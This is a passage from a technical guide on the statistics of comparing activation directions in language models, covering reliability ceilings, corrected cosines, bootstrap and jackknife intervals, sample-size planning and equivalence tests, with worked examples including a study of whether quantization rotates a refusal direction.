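To estimate the ceiling, Liu and colleagues split the patients in their training data into halves, computed the same vector in each half and took the cosine between the two estimates. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two vectors being compared stayed close to the ceiling for the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. They plot the ceiling for each layer but do not tabulate it, so readers cannot calculate a corrected cosine.

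Two features of the method could make the vectors look closer to identical than they are. Liu and colleagues do not mention a Spearman–Brown correction, so their ceiling probably applies to half the data and is slightly too low. The same patients also contribute to both vectors, so shared errors can raise the cosine. Both effects are likely to be small, because each half contained about 300 patients and each patient appeared under both cost ratios.

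Splitting by patient matters more, because all the patients saw the same wording. In a separate test of the models' outputs, increasing the stated cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times raised Qwen-2.5-32B's log-odds of predicting high risk by 0.46 under one phrasing and lowered them by 1.45 under another. Both 95 per cent intervals over patients were less than 0.1 wide. The test measured outputs rather than vectors, but it shows that a result can be very stable across patients and still reverse when the wording changes.

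Neuroscientists face the same choice when they split repeated recordings. *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (Raju, 2026) compared the distances between neural responses to different stimuli in ten mice. Agreement between halves was 0.027 higher when both halves mixed early and late trials than when one half held the early trials and the other the late ones. This difference is considerable relative to the average reliability in the main analysis, which was only 0.040. A language model does not tire during an experiment, but prompts written in batches can differ systematically from one batch to the next, and random splits will hide those differences.

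Sometimes both halves share an unwanted similarity however the data are split. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, analysed brain recordings from adults who viewed street scenes in two blocks. Everyone saw the same scenes in the same block, so any general difference between the blocks made the participants' brain responses agree for reasons unrelated to the images. Subtracting each block's average response lowered the ceiling from 0.281 to 0.193. A template used in every pair of a steering dataset could raise the ceiling in the same way, and detecting this would require new templates.

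### Errors that both vectors share

The ceiling assumes that the errors in the two vectors are independent. Using the same questions for both vectors could raise the observed cosine without raising either vector's reliability, which would make the corrected cosine too high.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured this effect when comparing tables of similarities, rather than single vectors, between two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B. Building both tables from the same sentences raised their agreement by 0.035 (standard error 0.016), so the paper's main results use different sentences for the two tables.

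Sharing data can matter much more when both quantities contain the same noisy measurement. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested how irrelevant text before a question changes a model's accuracy on it. The size of the change seemed strongly related to how uncertain the model was without the extra text, but both measures used the same baseline answers. With separate baseline answers for each measure, the rank correlation was only 0.21.

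If the team has only one set of questions for both vectors, it can compute the steering vector from half A and the prompt shift from half B, so that the two share no questions. It can then swap the halves and average the cosine over many splits. Each vector uses only half the data, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$, without the Spearman–Brown step. With the reliabilities in the invented example, the cosine would average about 0.443 against a ceiling of 0.592, which again gives a corrected cosine of 0.75.

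### Corrected cosines above 1

A corrected cosine can exceed 1, even though the cosine between the true directions cannot. Sampling noise alone can cause this. If the true directions are identical and the correction is unbiased, roughly half of all corrected cosines will be above 1. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* treats such a value as a sign that the assumptions have failed, which is another possible cause, and shared errors would be the obvious reason for that failure.

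Tan and Deng obtained corrected similarities above 1 when they tested whether the brain's response to a street scene depends on the judgement a viewer is about to make, such as how safe or beautiful it is. They compared the pattern of responses before one kind of judgement in half the participants with the pattern before another kind in the other half, and divided the similarity by $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$. The two groups had no participants in common, so errors specific to a participant could not explain a high result. The corrected similarity was still 1.06 over the main period and 1.22 between 300 and 500 milliseconds, where the reliability was only 0.084.

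Tan and Deng point out that dividing by noisy estimates of reliability biases the result upwards. In a simulation where the judgement had no effect, the corrected value was 1.015. They also tried dividing the average similarity between judgements by the average similarity within them. This is less sensitive to noise in individual reliabilities, but it still gave 1.05 and 1.17, so noisy division may not be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that a bias of this size could hide a real effect of the judgement.

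Low reliability makes the correction unstable because a small error in $r$ changes the ceiling by a large factor. Suppose the estimate of $r$ could be off by 0.04 either way:

| Estimated $r$ | Range of $r$ | Range of $\sqrt R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.14 to 0.41 |

The error changes the corrected cosine by about 3 per cent at $r = 0.82$, but at $r = 0.05$ the largest possible result is almost three times the smallest. If the average split-half cosine is zero or negative, no correction is possible, and the data have not established a direction to compare.

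Rounding values above 1 down to 1 would hide the noise and any failed assumption, so it is better to report them unchanged, next to the raw cosine and both reliabilities.

Reliabilities also help in interpreting an observed value near zero, even though dividing zero by a ceiling still gives zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the effects of irrelevant text on individual questions were almost uncorrelated between models. That would be weak evidence of a real difference between the models if the measured effects were mostly noise. Similarly, a cosine of 0.03 is strong evidence against a shared direction when the ceiling is 0.9, but weak evidence when the ceiling is 0.1.

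### Squared lengths from products across halves

The correction can also work on lengths instead of cosines. The ordinary squared length $\lVert\hat v\rVert^2$ is too large, because it contains the squared length of the error. But the dot product $\hat v_A\cdot\hat v_B$ contains two independent errors, so its expected value is exactly $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Averaged over all possible splits into equal halves, it equals

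$$\hat L^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} d_i\cdot d_j = \lVert\hat v\rVert^2 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma_\Delta}{n},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_\Delta$ is the sample covariance of the pair differences. The team can calculate the right-hand side directly, without making any splits. The corrected cosine is then

$$\frac{\hat v\cdot\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat L_v^2\,\hat L_p^2}},$$

and each vector's reliability is $\hat L^2/\lVert\hat v\rVert^2$. In the invented example, take both true vectors to have length 1. The squared lengths of the estimates are then about 1.11 and 1.67, their dot product is 0.75, and dividing by the true lengths gives a corrected cosine of 0.75 again.

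This version requires no Spearman–Brown step and no averaging of cosines. If the data contain related items, the sum should include only products between different topics or scenarios, and the divisor should count only those products. This version still assumes independence, since errors common to the steering vector and the prompt shift would raise $\hat v\cdot\hat p$.

Neuroscientists use the same idea to measure the distance between two patterns of brain activity. Tan and Deng, following Walther and colleagues (2016), divided each person's trials into $K = 3$ parts and calculated the difference $\delta_k$ between the responses to two scenes in each part. Their squared distance is the average product between different parts:

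$$\hat d^{\,2} = \frac{\bigl\lVert\sum_k\delta_k\bigr\rVert^2-\sum_k\lVert\delta_k\rVert^2}{K(K-1)}.$$

An ordinary squared distance is positive even when the two scenes evoke the same response, because noise separates the averages, but this one has an expected value of zero in that case. Tan and Deng checked it in 200 simulations with no real differences and found a mean of 0.028, with a standard error of 0.041. They first rescaled the recordings to equalise the noise across directions. Rescaling activations this way would change the cosine, so a team that wants the cosine in the raw residual stream should skip this step.

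Variance-based estimates of reliability can agree closely with estimates from repeated splitting. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models understand abstract concepts, calculated the reliability of human responses both ways. The result from the variance formula and the average over 1,000 random splits, after the Spearman–Brown correction, differed by at most 0.007.

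The noise must be subtracted from the squared length before the noise ratio is calculated. In Varshney's simulation, with 2048 dimensions and 256 prompts per class, the uncorrected estimate was 5.00 when the true $\rho$ was 3.0. When the true $\rho$ was 0.5, the uncorrected estimate was still 4.03, because almost all the measured length was noise. The corrected estimates were 2.99 and 0.44.

In the weaker case, the true reliability is about 0.015, but the uncorrected estimate of $\rho$ implies a reliability of 0.50. This happens with any weak vector because the expected squared length of $\hat v$ is at least its noise variance. A noise ratio calculated from the raw length therefore rarely gives a reliability much below 0.5, even when there is no signal.

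When the signal is very weak, subtraction can make $\hat L^2$ negative. This happened in 31 per cent of Varshney's simulations with $\rho = 0.5$. Varshney replaced those values with zero, which explains part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.5. Zero is a usable estimate of a vector's squared length, but it leaves the corrected cosine undefined.

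## Sample size and bootstrap intervals

A pilot study can show how much data a comparison needs. Solving the reliability formula $R = 1/(1+t/n)$ for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{tR}{1-R}.$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes $9t$ examples, where $t$ is the noise ratio. Reaching 0.95 takes $19t$, and 0.99 takes $99t$. The invented steering vector, with $t = 22.2$, reaches 0.90 with its 200 pairs. The prompt shift, with $t = 33.3$, would need 300 questions for the same reliability, but the team has 50.

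### Planning from a pilot

The pilot's job is to estimate $t$, with the noise subtracted from the squared length as before:

$$\hat t = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma_\Delta}{\lVert\hat v\rVert^2 - \operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma_\Delta/n}.$$

If the true prompt shift has length 1, the estimate from 50 questions has a squared length of about 1.67, of which 0.67 is noise. Dividing 33.3 by 1.67 instead of 1 would give a noise ratio of 20 and lead to a plan for 180 questions, whose actual reliability would be 0.84. With no signal, the uncorrected ratio would be about 50 and would lead to a plan for about 450 questions, even though no number would be enough.

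The split-half cosine $r$ gives the same information, since $t = n(1-r)/(2r)$. Such a plan is rough, because if the prompt shift's $r$ of 0.43 could be off by 0.10 either way, the team could need anywhere from 200 to 460 questions.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, provide real figures to plan with. They wrote pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, with four pairs on each topic, and computed a sentiment vector in each language. Their split-half cosines come from 15 topics, divided into groups of seven and eight so that no topic appears in both halves. The noise ratio per topic is then about $7.5(1/r - 1)$. For Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, the formula gives these sample sizes:

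| Language | Split-half cosine (95% interval) | Topics for $R = 0.90$ | Topics at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.852 (0.792 to 0.911) | 12 | 7 to 18 |
| Hausa | 0.703 (0.606 to 0.800) | 29 | 17 to 44 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 (−0.100 to 0.302) | About 600 | About 160 to no finite number |

The Yoruba pilot is too weak to plan from, beyond the fact that 15 topics are nowhere near enough.

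Classification accuracy would have been a poor substitute for these cosines. In AfroLlama, another of the four models, a linear classifier identified Yoruba sentiment with 74 per cent accuracy at a layer where the split-half cosine was only 0.33. The split-half cosine also depended on how the vector was computed. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, it was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for the weights of a logistic regression classifier. Said and colleagues found that differences of means had the higher cosine in all 23 combinations of model, language and token position that they could compare, although they had chosen the layers to suit that method.

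They chose those layers using ten other topics. An analyst who picks the layer with the highest split-half cosine and then uses that same cosine for planning will underestimate $t$, because that layer's cosine is probably highest partly by chance.

### Where to spend the next example

In the version of the invented example with 10 scenarios of 20 paraphrases each, the reliability was 0.72. Here $n$ has to count scenarios. Adding paraphrases would not shrink the scenario quirks, which contribute a quarter of the true vector's squared length, so the reliability could never exceed $1/1.25 = 0.80$. To reach 0.90, the team could write 35 scenarios with 20 paraphrases each (700 pairs) or 273 scenarios with one pair each. New scenarios are harder to write than paraphrases, but they raise the reliability much more.

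The sample sizes for the two vectors also need a sensible balance, because the ceiling $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$ can't exceed the square root of the lower reliability. If the prompt shift is estimated from 50 questions, adding unlimited steering pairs would raise the ceiling only from 0.73 to 0.77. Adding 250 questions and no pairs would raise it to 0.90.

For a fixed number of inputs, the best split gives each vector a share roughly proportional to $\sqrt t$. The team has 250 inputs, and splitting them into 110 pairs and 140 questions would have given a ceiling of 0.82. This split would have required the same number of model runs, and questions are usually quicker to write than contrasting dialogues.

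High reliability raises the expected cosine, but the cosine's precision depends on how much of the noise lies along the directions being compared. The pilot's standard error reflects this, and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

### Braun's convergence study

Convergence curves are the best-known kind of evidence on how many pairs a steering vector needs. Braun plotted one for each of 36 behaviour datasets, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. He computed a reference vector from 500 pairs in each dataset, then drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and took the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. In most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most datasets, and used 250 in his other experiments.

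The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so each subset shares its errors with the vector it is meant to match. Write the subset's vector as $\mu + e_n$ and the reference as $\mu + e_{500}$. Every pair in the subset also enters the reference with weight 1/500, so the expected product $e_n\cdot e_{500}$ is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_\Delta/500$ instead of zero. The expected cosine is then

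$$\frac{1+t/500}{\sqrt{(1+t/n)(1+t/500)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+t/500}{1+t/n}}.$$

A value of 0.9 at $n = 100$ implies a noise ratio of about 31. For a dataset with that ratio, the agreement depends heavily on what the 100-pair vector is compared with:

| Compared with a vector from 100 pairs ($t = 31$) | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| The 500-pair reference that contains them | 0.90 |
| The true direction | 0.87 |
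| A reference from 500 other pairs | 0.85 |
| A vector from 100 other pairs | 0.76 |

The last figure is the reliability, which is used to compute the ceiling. At this noise ratio, a reliability of 0.90 requires about 280 pairs, while 150 pairs give 0.83. That may be plenty for steering, but it is a poor basis for claiming that two vectors differ.

Even pure noise would produce a rising curve. As $t$ grows without limit, the formula tends to $\sqrt{n/500}$, which is 0.45 at 100 pairs and 0.55 at 150. Braun's datasets gave far higher values, so they clearly contain a signal. The curves also rose faster for behaviours that were easier to steer, as expected if those behaviours have lower noise ratios.

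Braun and colleagues report cosines above 0.99 for vectors computed from 200 to 500 examples. At a noise ratio of 31, two vectors computed from separate sets of 500 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.94. Their datasets contain 1,000 samples each, so two random draws of 500 share at least half their pairs on average, and this overlap probably explains part of the near-perfect agreement. They compared prompt types using 250 pairs, which would give a reliability of about 0.89. Sampling noise could then account for much of the gap between 1 and the highest cosine between prompt types, 0.86, but not for cosines near the lowest, 0.07.

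### Bootstrapping the cosine

To put an interval around an observed cosine, an analyst can use the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it. For the invented comparison, it works as follows:

1. Choose the unit to resample. This is the largest group of related inputs, such as a scenario with all its paraphrases.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, with replacement. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
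3. Recompute both vectors and their cosine.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record the cosines.

The steering pairs and the prompt questions come from separate data, so the team resamples them separately. If the same questions had produced both vectors, the team would have to use each draw of questions for both and keep all of a question's activations together, including any shared neutral runs. Otherwise, the resampling would lose the dependence between the two vectors' errors and give the wrong spread.

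Let $d_i$ be the difference for steering pair $i$ and $g_j$ the difference for question $j$, and let $w_i$ and $u_j$ count how often a draw includes them. Then

$$\cos{}^* = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_iu_j\, d_i\cdot g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} w_iw_k\, d_i\cdot d_k}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j,l} u_ju_l\, g_j\cdot g_l}},$$

so three tables of dot products, computed once, are enough for every draw.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) resamples shared units in this way. It compares how eight persona conditions shift ten value scores in people and in language models, using the same resampled conditions for both in each of its 10,000 bootstrap draws. Taking more draws would not increase the sample size beyond eight conditions.

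Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, used a riskier version of the bootstrap to test whether speech models represent sounds in a way that supports vector arithmetic. Each bootstrap estimate averaged cosines over 1,000 randomly drawn recordings of each sound, and ten such estimates gave a 99 per cent interval. Some sounds may have had as few as 50 recordings. Drawing 1,000 from 50 makes the interval about 4.5 times too narrow ($\sqrt{1000/50}$), because its width reflects the number of draws instead of the amount of data. Ten estimates are also too few to locate the outer half per cent at each end of the distribution, which a 99 per cent interval requires. Resampling recordings individually also ignores that some share a speaker.

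### Why the percentile interval sits too low

The simplest interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap cosines, is centred in the wrong place for difference vectors.

The sample vector $\hat v$ already contains one dose of sampling error. Resampling adds a second dose of about the same size, with expected squared length $\lVert\mu\rVert^2\,t/n$. Relative to the squared length of $\hat v$, this is

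$$\frac{t/n}{1+t/n} = 1-R.$$

The new errors average to zero in the dot product but lengthen both vectors, so the bootstrap cosines centre on

$$\cos{}^* \approx \frac{\cos(\hat v,\hat p)}{\sqrt{(2-R_1)(2-R_2)}}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, the divisor is $\sqrt{1.1\times1.4} \approx 1.24$, so the observed cosine of 0.55 falls to about 0.44 under the bootstrap. The team would expect the same cosine from half its data. A bootstrap sample has as many entries as the original, but repeats give some pairs too much weight, so its average is about as noisy as one from $n/2$ distinct pairs.

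If the team's bootstrap cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, the percentile interval is 0.28 to 0.60. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it would be 0.38 to 0.50, which excludes the cosine the team observed. The bootstrap cosines are centered below the observed cosine, which makes the agreement look weaker against both a null baseline and the ceiling.

The problem nearly disappears for highly reliable vectors. Varshney's vectors from 256 prompts per class have reliabilities of at least 0.989, so two such vectors would lose about 1 per cent of their cosine. The questionnaire study avoids the problem by concatenating the shifts from different conditions instead of averaging them, so resampling changes each condition's weight without adding noise to the entries.

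### Better intervals

Building a better interval requires choosing which quantity it should cover. It could cover the cosine expected from samples of the present size, which the observed 0.55 estimates, or the cosine between the true directions, which the corrected 0.75 estimates.

For the first, the analyst needs only a standard error to put around the observed value. The jackknife provides one by leaving out one unit at a time and recomputing the cosine. For a sample of $m$ units,

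$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\cos{}_{(-j)} - \overline{\cos}_{(-)}\right)^2,$$

where $\cos_{(-j)}$ is the cosine without unit $j$ and the bar denotes the average over all such omissions. If the two vectors come from separate data, the analyst does this for each sample while keeping the other vector fixed, then adds the two variances. Leaving out one unit barely changes the noise, so there is no shift like the bootstrap's.

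Said and colleagues used the jackknife on their 15 topics, removing the same topic from both vectors whenever they compared two sources of text. They checked the method on synthetic data with 16 to 1,536 dimensions, including weak signals and uneven noise. Their nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 93.3 to 99.7 per cent of cases. They did not simulate intervals around the ceiling and do not claim the same accuracy for them.

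Subsampling leaves out many units at once. The team could repeatedly drop a random 10 per cent of both samples and recompute the cosine. Because each draw keeps 90 per cent of the data, the cosines vary too little, and their standard deviation must be multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$ to estimate the standard error. The average cosine across draws is about 0.535, only slightly below the full-sample value of 0.55.

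The jackknife and the bootstrap can both overstate the standard error when the two vectors are noisy. Part of the variance of $\hat v\cdot\hat p$ comes from the product of the two errors. The jackknife counts this part twice, once for each sample, because the vector it holds fixed also contains error. The bootstrap counts it three times, although resampling also lengthens the vectors, which reduces the spread of the cosines. The extra variance matters most when the effective dimension is low, because the two errors are then more likely to line up.

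The basic interval, which reflects the percentile interval around the observed value, is a standard suggestion for the cosine between true directions. In the invented example, this turns 0.28 to 0.60 into 0.50 to 0.82, centred on 0.66. The reflection moves the interval in the right direction but not far enough. The bootstrap treats $\hat v$ as the true vector, and $\hat v$ is longer than $\mu$, so the same amount of noise lowers the cosine less in the bootstrap than it did in the original sample.

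Bias-corrected percentile intervals share this weakness, and they can also require percentiles too extreme to estimate. About 91 per cent of the team's bootstrap cosines would lie below 0.55, so the correction would use much higher percentiles. The upper end would be the 99.9998th percentile, which 10,000 draws are too few to estimate.

The more direct remedy is to bootstrap the corrected cosine, recomputing the reliabilities in every draw. This works only if the analyst keeps track of duplicates. When a resample contains two copies of a pair, a random split often puts one copy in each half, and the halves then agree because they share data. The expected split-half cosine becomes

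$$r^* \approx \frac{1+t/n}{1+3t/n}.$$

For the prompt shift, this is 0.56 instead of 0.43. For a vector with no signal at all, it is 1/3.

With duplicates mixed across the halves, the team's ceiling rises to about 0.81 while the bootstrap cosine falls to 0.44. The "corrected" cosine is then 0.55, exactly where it was before correction. Assigning each original pair to a half before resampling solves this. The ceiling then falls to 0.59, in step with the cosine, and their ratio returns to 0.75. In the version without splits, the same rule means using only products between different original pairs:

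$$\hat L^{*2} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq k} w_iw_k\,d_i\cdot d_k}{\sum_{i\neq k} w_iw_k}.$$

If the data come in scenarios, the products should be between different scenarios.

| Method | Centre in the invented example | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.44 | Neither |
| Jackknife or subsampling error around the observed cosine | 0.55 | Expected cosine at this sample size |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.66 | True directions, with part of the bias left |
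| Bootstrapped corrected cosine, duplicates mixed | 0.55 | Neither; the correction has cancelled out |
| Bootstrapped corrected cosine, duplicates kept together | 0.75 | True directions |

Suppose the last method gives a standard deviation of 0.14, which includes the uncertainty of the ceiling. The interval for the true cosine is then roughly 0.48 to 1.02, so 50 questions are too few to rule out identical directions.

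The ceiling and the cosine should be resampled together, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, Said and colleagues compared the sentiment vector from native writing with the one from machine translations. The cosine was 0.524 (0.335 to 0.713) and the ceiling was 0.772 (0.693 to 0.851). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference was 0.042 to 0.454. They warn that the ceiling requires independent errors, which may not hold here because the two sets of texts share topics.

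The bootstrap has similar problems in linear regression when the number of variables $p$ is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations $n$. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, found that resampling whole observations gave intervals so wide that they were nearly useless, even for a single coefficient. For least squares, the jackknife overstated the variance by a factor of $1/(1-p/n)$, which is two when $p$ is half of $n$. They also tried bias corrections and found them erratic.

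El Karoui and Purdom's results on regression are a warning by analogy, because regression has difficulties that a difference of means does not. The projection of $\hat v$ onto one fixed direction is an average of ordinary numbers, and the bootstrap works well for it. The cosine is harder because it also depends on the norm of $\hat v$, which accumulates errors over thousands of coordinates. The safest check is to simulate data with the pilot's noise and a known cosine, then measure how often the chosen interval contains that cosine.

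### Spread over splits is not a standard error

Random splits and subsets of one dataset also produce a range of cosines, which readers can easily mistake for a confidence interval. Braun's error bars show the standard deviation over 25 draws from the same 500 pairs. If each draw included all 500 pairs, the draws would be identical and the standard deviation would be zero, however noisy the reference vector was.

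In the study of mouse recordings, Raju separates variation between random draws from variation between mice. Each recording's reliability is an average over up to 100 random draws of neurons and trials, and Raju describes the spread of those draws as Monte Carlo variation. More draws would make the average more stable but add no information about other mice. The statistical tests therefore treat the ten mice as the sample, even though the data include 312 recordings.

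An interval that combines random splits with bootstrap resampling is harder to interpret. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) measures how consistently people judge the unnaturalness of images. It divides the participants into random halves 10,000 times and pairs each division with a bootstrap sample of the scenes. The resulting 95 per cent range includes variation between splits, which averaging over the splits would remove. It omits the uncertainty from recruiting these particular participants, because the splits only rearrange them. Measuring that uncertainty would require resampling the participants and keeping all copies of a person in the same half.

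Varshney used the spread over splits as a margin. In a model with 4-bit weights, 200 random splits gave an average cosine of 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Varshney did not divide by $\sqrt{200}$, which would have given a standard error of 0.0004, because the splits share data. The decision rule instead required a deficit of at least two standard deviations. Varshney describes the rule as conservative and uncalibrated, which is fair because the spread over splits has no fixed relation to the error of the cosine being tested.

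Even a correctly computed bootstrap interval over inputs accounts only for what the analyst resamples. Said and colleagues held the chosen layer fixed when they computed their interval for Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, 0.606 to 0.800. They also repeated the whole analysis 20 times, each time dividing the topics differently into one set for choosing the layer and another for measuring agreement. The split-half cosine ranged from 0.309 to 0.703, with a median of 0.563, which is below the interval. These 20 results reuse the same 25 topics, so their range is not a confidence interval, but they show that the choice of layer and topics can move the result by more than the reported interval suggests. To include that choice in the interval, an analyst has to repeat the layer selection inside every resample.

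## Reaching a verdict from the baselines, the ceiling and the interval

The baselines, the ceiling and the interval together lead to one of four verdicts. The order of the tests matters because a cosine near the ceiling is not evidence about uncertainty specifically if unrelated contrasts produce cosines just as close to it.

| Verdict | Compared with chance | Compared with unrelated contrasts | Interval for the corrected cosine |
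|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement detected | Within the baseline | Not needed | Not needed |
| Agreement explained by shared components | Above | Within their range | Not needed |
| Partial agreement specific to the concept | Above | Above | Entirely below 1 |
| No detected difference from identical directions | Above | Above | Includes 1 |

"Chance" here means both the covariance-matched draws and the randomised labels, applied to each vector in turn. A claim of specific agreement has to pass all these tests and the comparison with unrelated contrasts. Each test can use the ordinary 5 per cent level without a correction for multiple testing, because every added requirement makes the claim harder to establish.

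The verdict "explained by shared components" means only that shared components would be enough to produce the cosine. There may still be some agreement on the concept. "No detected difference" can describe an interval from 0.95 to 1.01 or one from 0.30 to 1.20, so the verdict should never appear without its interval.

### When the ceiling is too low

Some comparisons don't support any of these verdicts. The Yoruba sentiment vector that Said and colleagues computed from 15 topics has a reliability of about 0.18, and two vectors as noisy as that would have a ceiling of 0.18. In a layer with an effective dimension of 20, about 5 per cent of pairs of unrelated vectors have a cosine above 0.37. Two vectors this noisy would therefore usually fail the test against chance even if their true directions were identical. The report should call such a comparison undecidable, even though "no agreement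 detected" would be literally true.

Noise also narrows the gap between the ceiling and the unrelated contrasts. In the invented example, the ceiling of 0.73 is 0.43 above the median contrast. With the same true directions but a ceiling of 0.18, the gap would be only about 0.11. It is best to check the ceiling before looking at the cosine. If the ceiling is below the 95th percentile of the chance baseline, the team needs more data first.

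### The verdict on the invented example

The team's cosine of 0.55 is 2.5 standard deviations above zero under the covariance-matched baseline, and the test that flips dialogue pairs clearly rejects chance when it uses the projection. Suppose a test that swaps the prompted and unprompted runs within the 50 questions also rejects chance. The cosine exceeds those of all ten unrelated contrasts, but ten contrasts cannot give a p-value below 0.09, so the evidence for specificity is provisional. The corrected cosine is 0.75, and its interval of roughly 0.48 to 1.02 includes 1.

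The verdict is "no detected difference from identical directions", and specificity is still provisional. The data are compatible with a single shared direction, but also with an instruction that is no closer to the steering vector than to one of the unrelated contrasts. The highest unrelated contrast, at 0.42, would have a corrected cosine of about 0.57 if it were as reliable as the steering vector, and the team's interval extends below 0.57. An interval for the difference between two cosines would be a fairer test than this rough comparison, because all eleven cosines use the same prompt shift and share some of its error.

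Adding 250 questions could change the verdict to partial agreement. The ceiling would rise to 0.90, and if most of the uncertainty comes from the questions, the interval would narrow to about 0.64 to 0.86 around the same estimate. A contrast between long and short answers, with no hedging in either, could change the verdict in the other direction. If that contrast also had a cosine of 0.55 with the prompt shift, length alone might explain the result.

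### What it takes to say "the same direction"

A claim that two directions are the same needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst fixes a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large:

$$H_0:\ \cos(\mu_1,\mu_2) \le 1-\delta.$$

Rejecting this hypothesis justifies calling the directions the same, within the margin. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction in which the quantities could differ. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that passing both tests at the 5 per cent level is equivalent to the 90 per cent interval lying wholly inside the margin. A true cosine cannot exceed 1, so only the lower end of the interval matters here.

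With a margin of 0.10, the lower end of the interval would have to exceed 0.90. With the standard deviation of 0.14 in the invented example, it is about 0.52. Even if the two true directions were identical, an estimate with this much error would pass only about 18 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires a standard error of 0.04, which would take roughly 12 times as much data.

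Knopov and Shvai found the same problem when they revisited a comparison of two ways to train an image model. The methods had scored within 0.006 of each other on a measure of how well the model separates familiar from unfamiliar images, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33 because there were only two training runs per method. Knopov and Shvai calculate that, even if the methods were truly equal, such a test had about a 3 per cent chance of showing equivalence, and that an 80 per cent chance would take 12 runs per method. The figure of 12 is very uncertain because four runs give a poor estimate of the variance, and the plausible range for the required number was 4 to 3,542.

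The analyst has to fix the margin in advance because almost any result passes with a wide enough one. The team could pass today by choosing a margin of 0.50. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have passed, but uses these margins to state which effects the data exclude, not to declare equivalence. It calls a result inconclusive when the bound is wider than any defensible margin, as with one bound of ±0.427 standard deviations. By the same reasoning, the team may say that its data rule out true cosines below about 0.52.

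A margin should depend on how the result will be used. Knopov and Shvai defend their margin of 0.01 by arguing that a smaller gain would not justify a more complicated training method, though they acknowledge that it was chosen only at the analysis stage of the original study. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of classifier on the activations of ten models with a margin of 0.03, twice its measured tolerance for differences among the best three layers. Basing the margin on a measurement makes it less arbitrary but does not establish that a difference of 0.03 is harmless.

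A steering vector with a cosine of 0.90 to the intended direction has a component along that direction equal to 90 per cent of its length, and a component at right angles equal to 44 per cent. Whether the component at right angles is acceptable depends on how it affects the model's output.

### A real case: does quantization rotate a refusal direction?

Varshney applied a rule of this kind to test whether quantization changes the refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. Varshney computed the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 89 prompts per class, simulated 8-bit and 4-bit storage, and recomputed the direction from the same prompts in each altered copy of the model.

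| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error in the weights | 0.0063 | 0.1066 |
| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Split-half cosine within the quantized model | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Split-half cosine at full precision, same splits | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
| Varshney's verdict | No movement detected | Rotation |

The rule is to report a rotation when the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the quantized model's split-half cosine, with the standard deviation taken over splits. At 4 bits the threshold is $0.9803 - 2\times0.0052 = 0.9699$, and the cosine of 0.9647 is below it, so this counts as a rotation. At 8 bits the cosine is far above the split-half cosine.

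The split-half value has to come from the quantized model because quantization can add noise as well as rotate the direction. The quantized activation is $h_q(x) = h(x) + D(x)$, where $D(x)$ is the change for prompt $x$. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels any part of $D$ that is the same for every prompt. A part that differs systematically between harmful and harmless prompts changes the true direction. The rest varies from prompt to prompt and adds noise only to the quantized model's estimate.

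A split-half value from the full-precision model would not reflect this extra noise, so the analyst could mistake the noise for rotation. If noise explained the lower cosine at 4 bits, the quantized model's own split-half cosine should have dropped too. It was only 0.0022 below the full-precision value, while the cosine between the two directions was 0.0156 below the quantized model's split-half value.

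The rule is conservative for two reasons. First, as Varshney points out, the two directions share most of their sampling error, while the two halves of a split share none. Second, each half contains only 44 or 45 prompts per class, while the directions under test use all 89. The Spearman–Brown formula raises the split-half cosine from 0.9803 to about 0.990 for the full sample, so the real gap is larger than the rule assumes.

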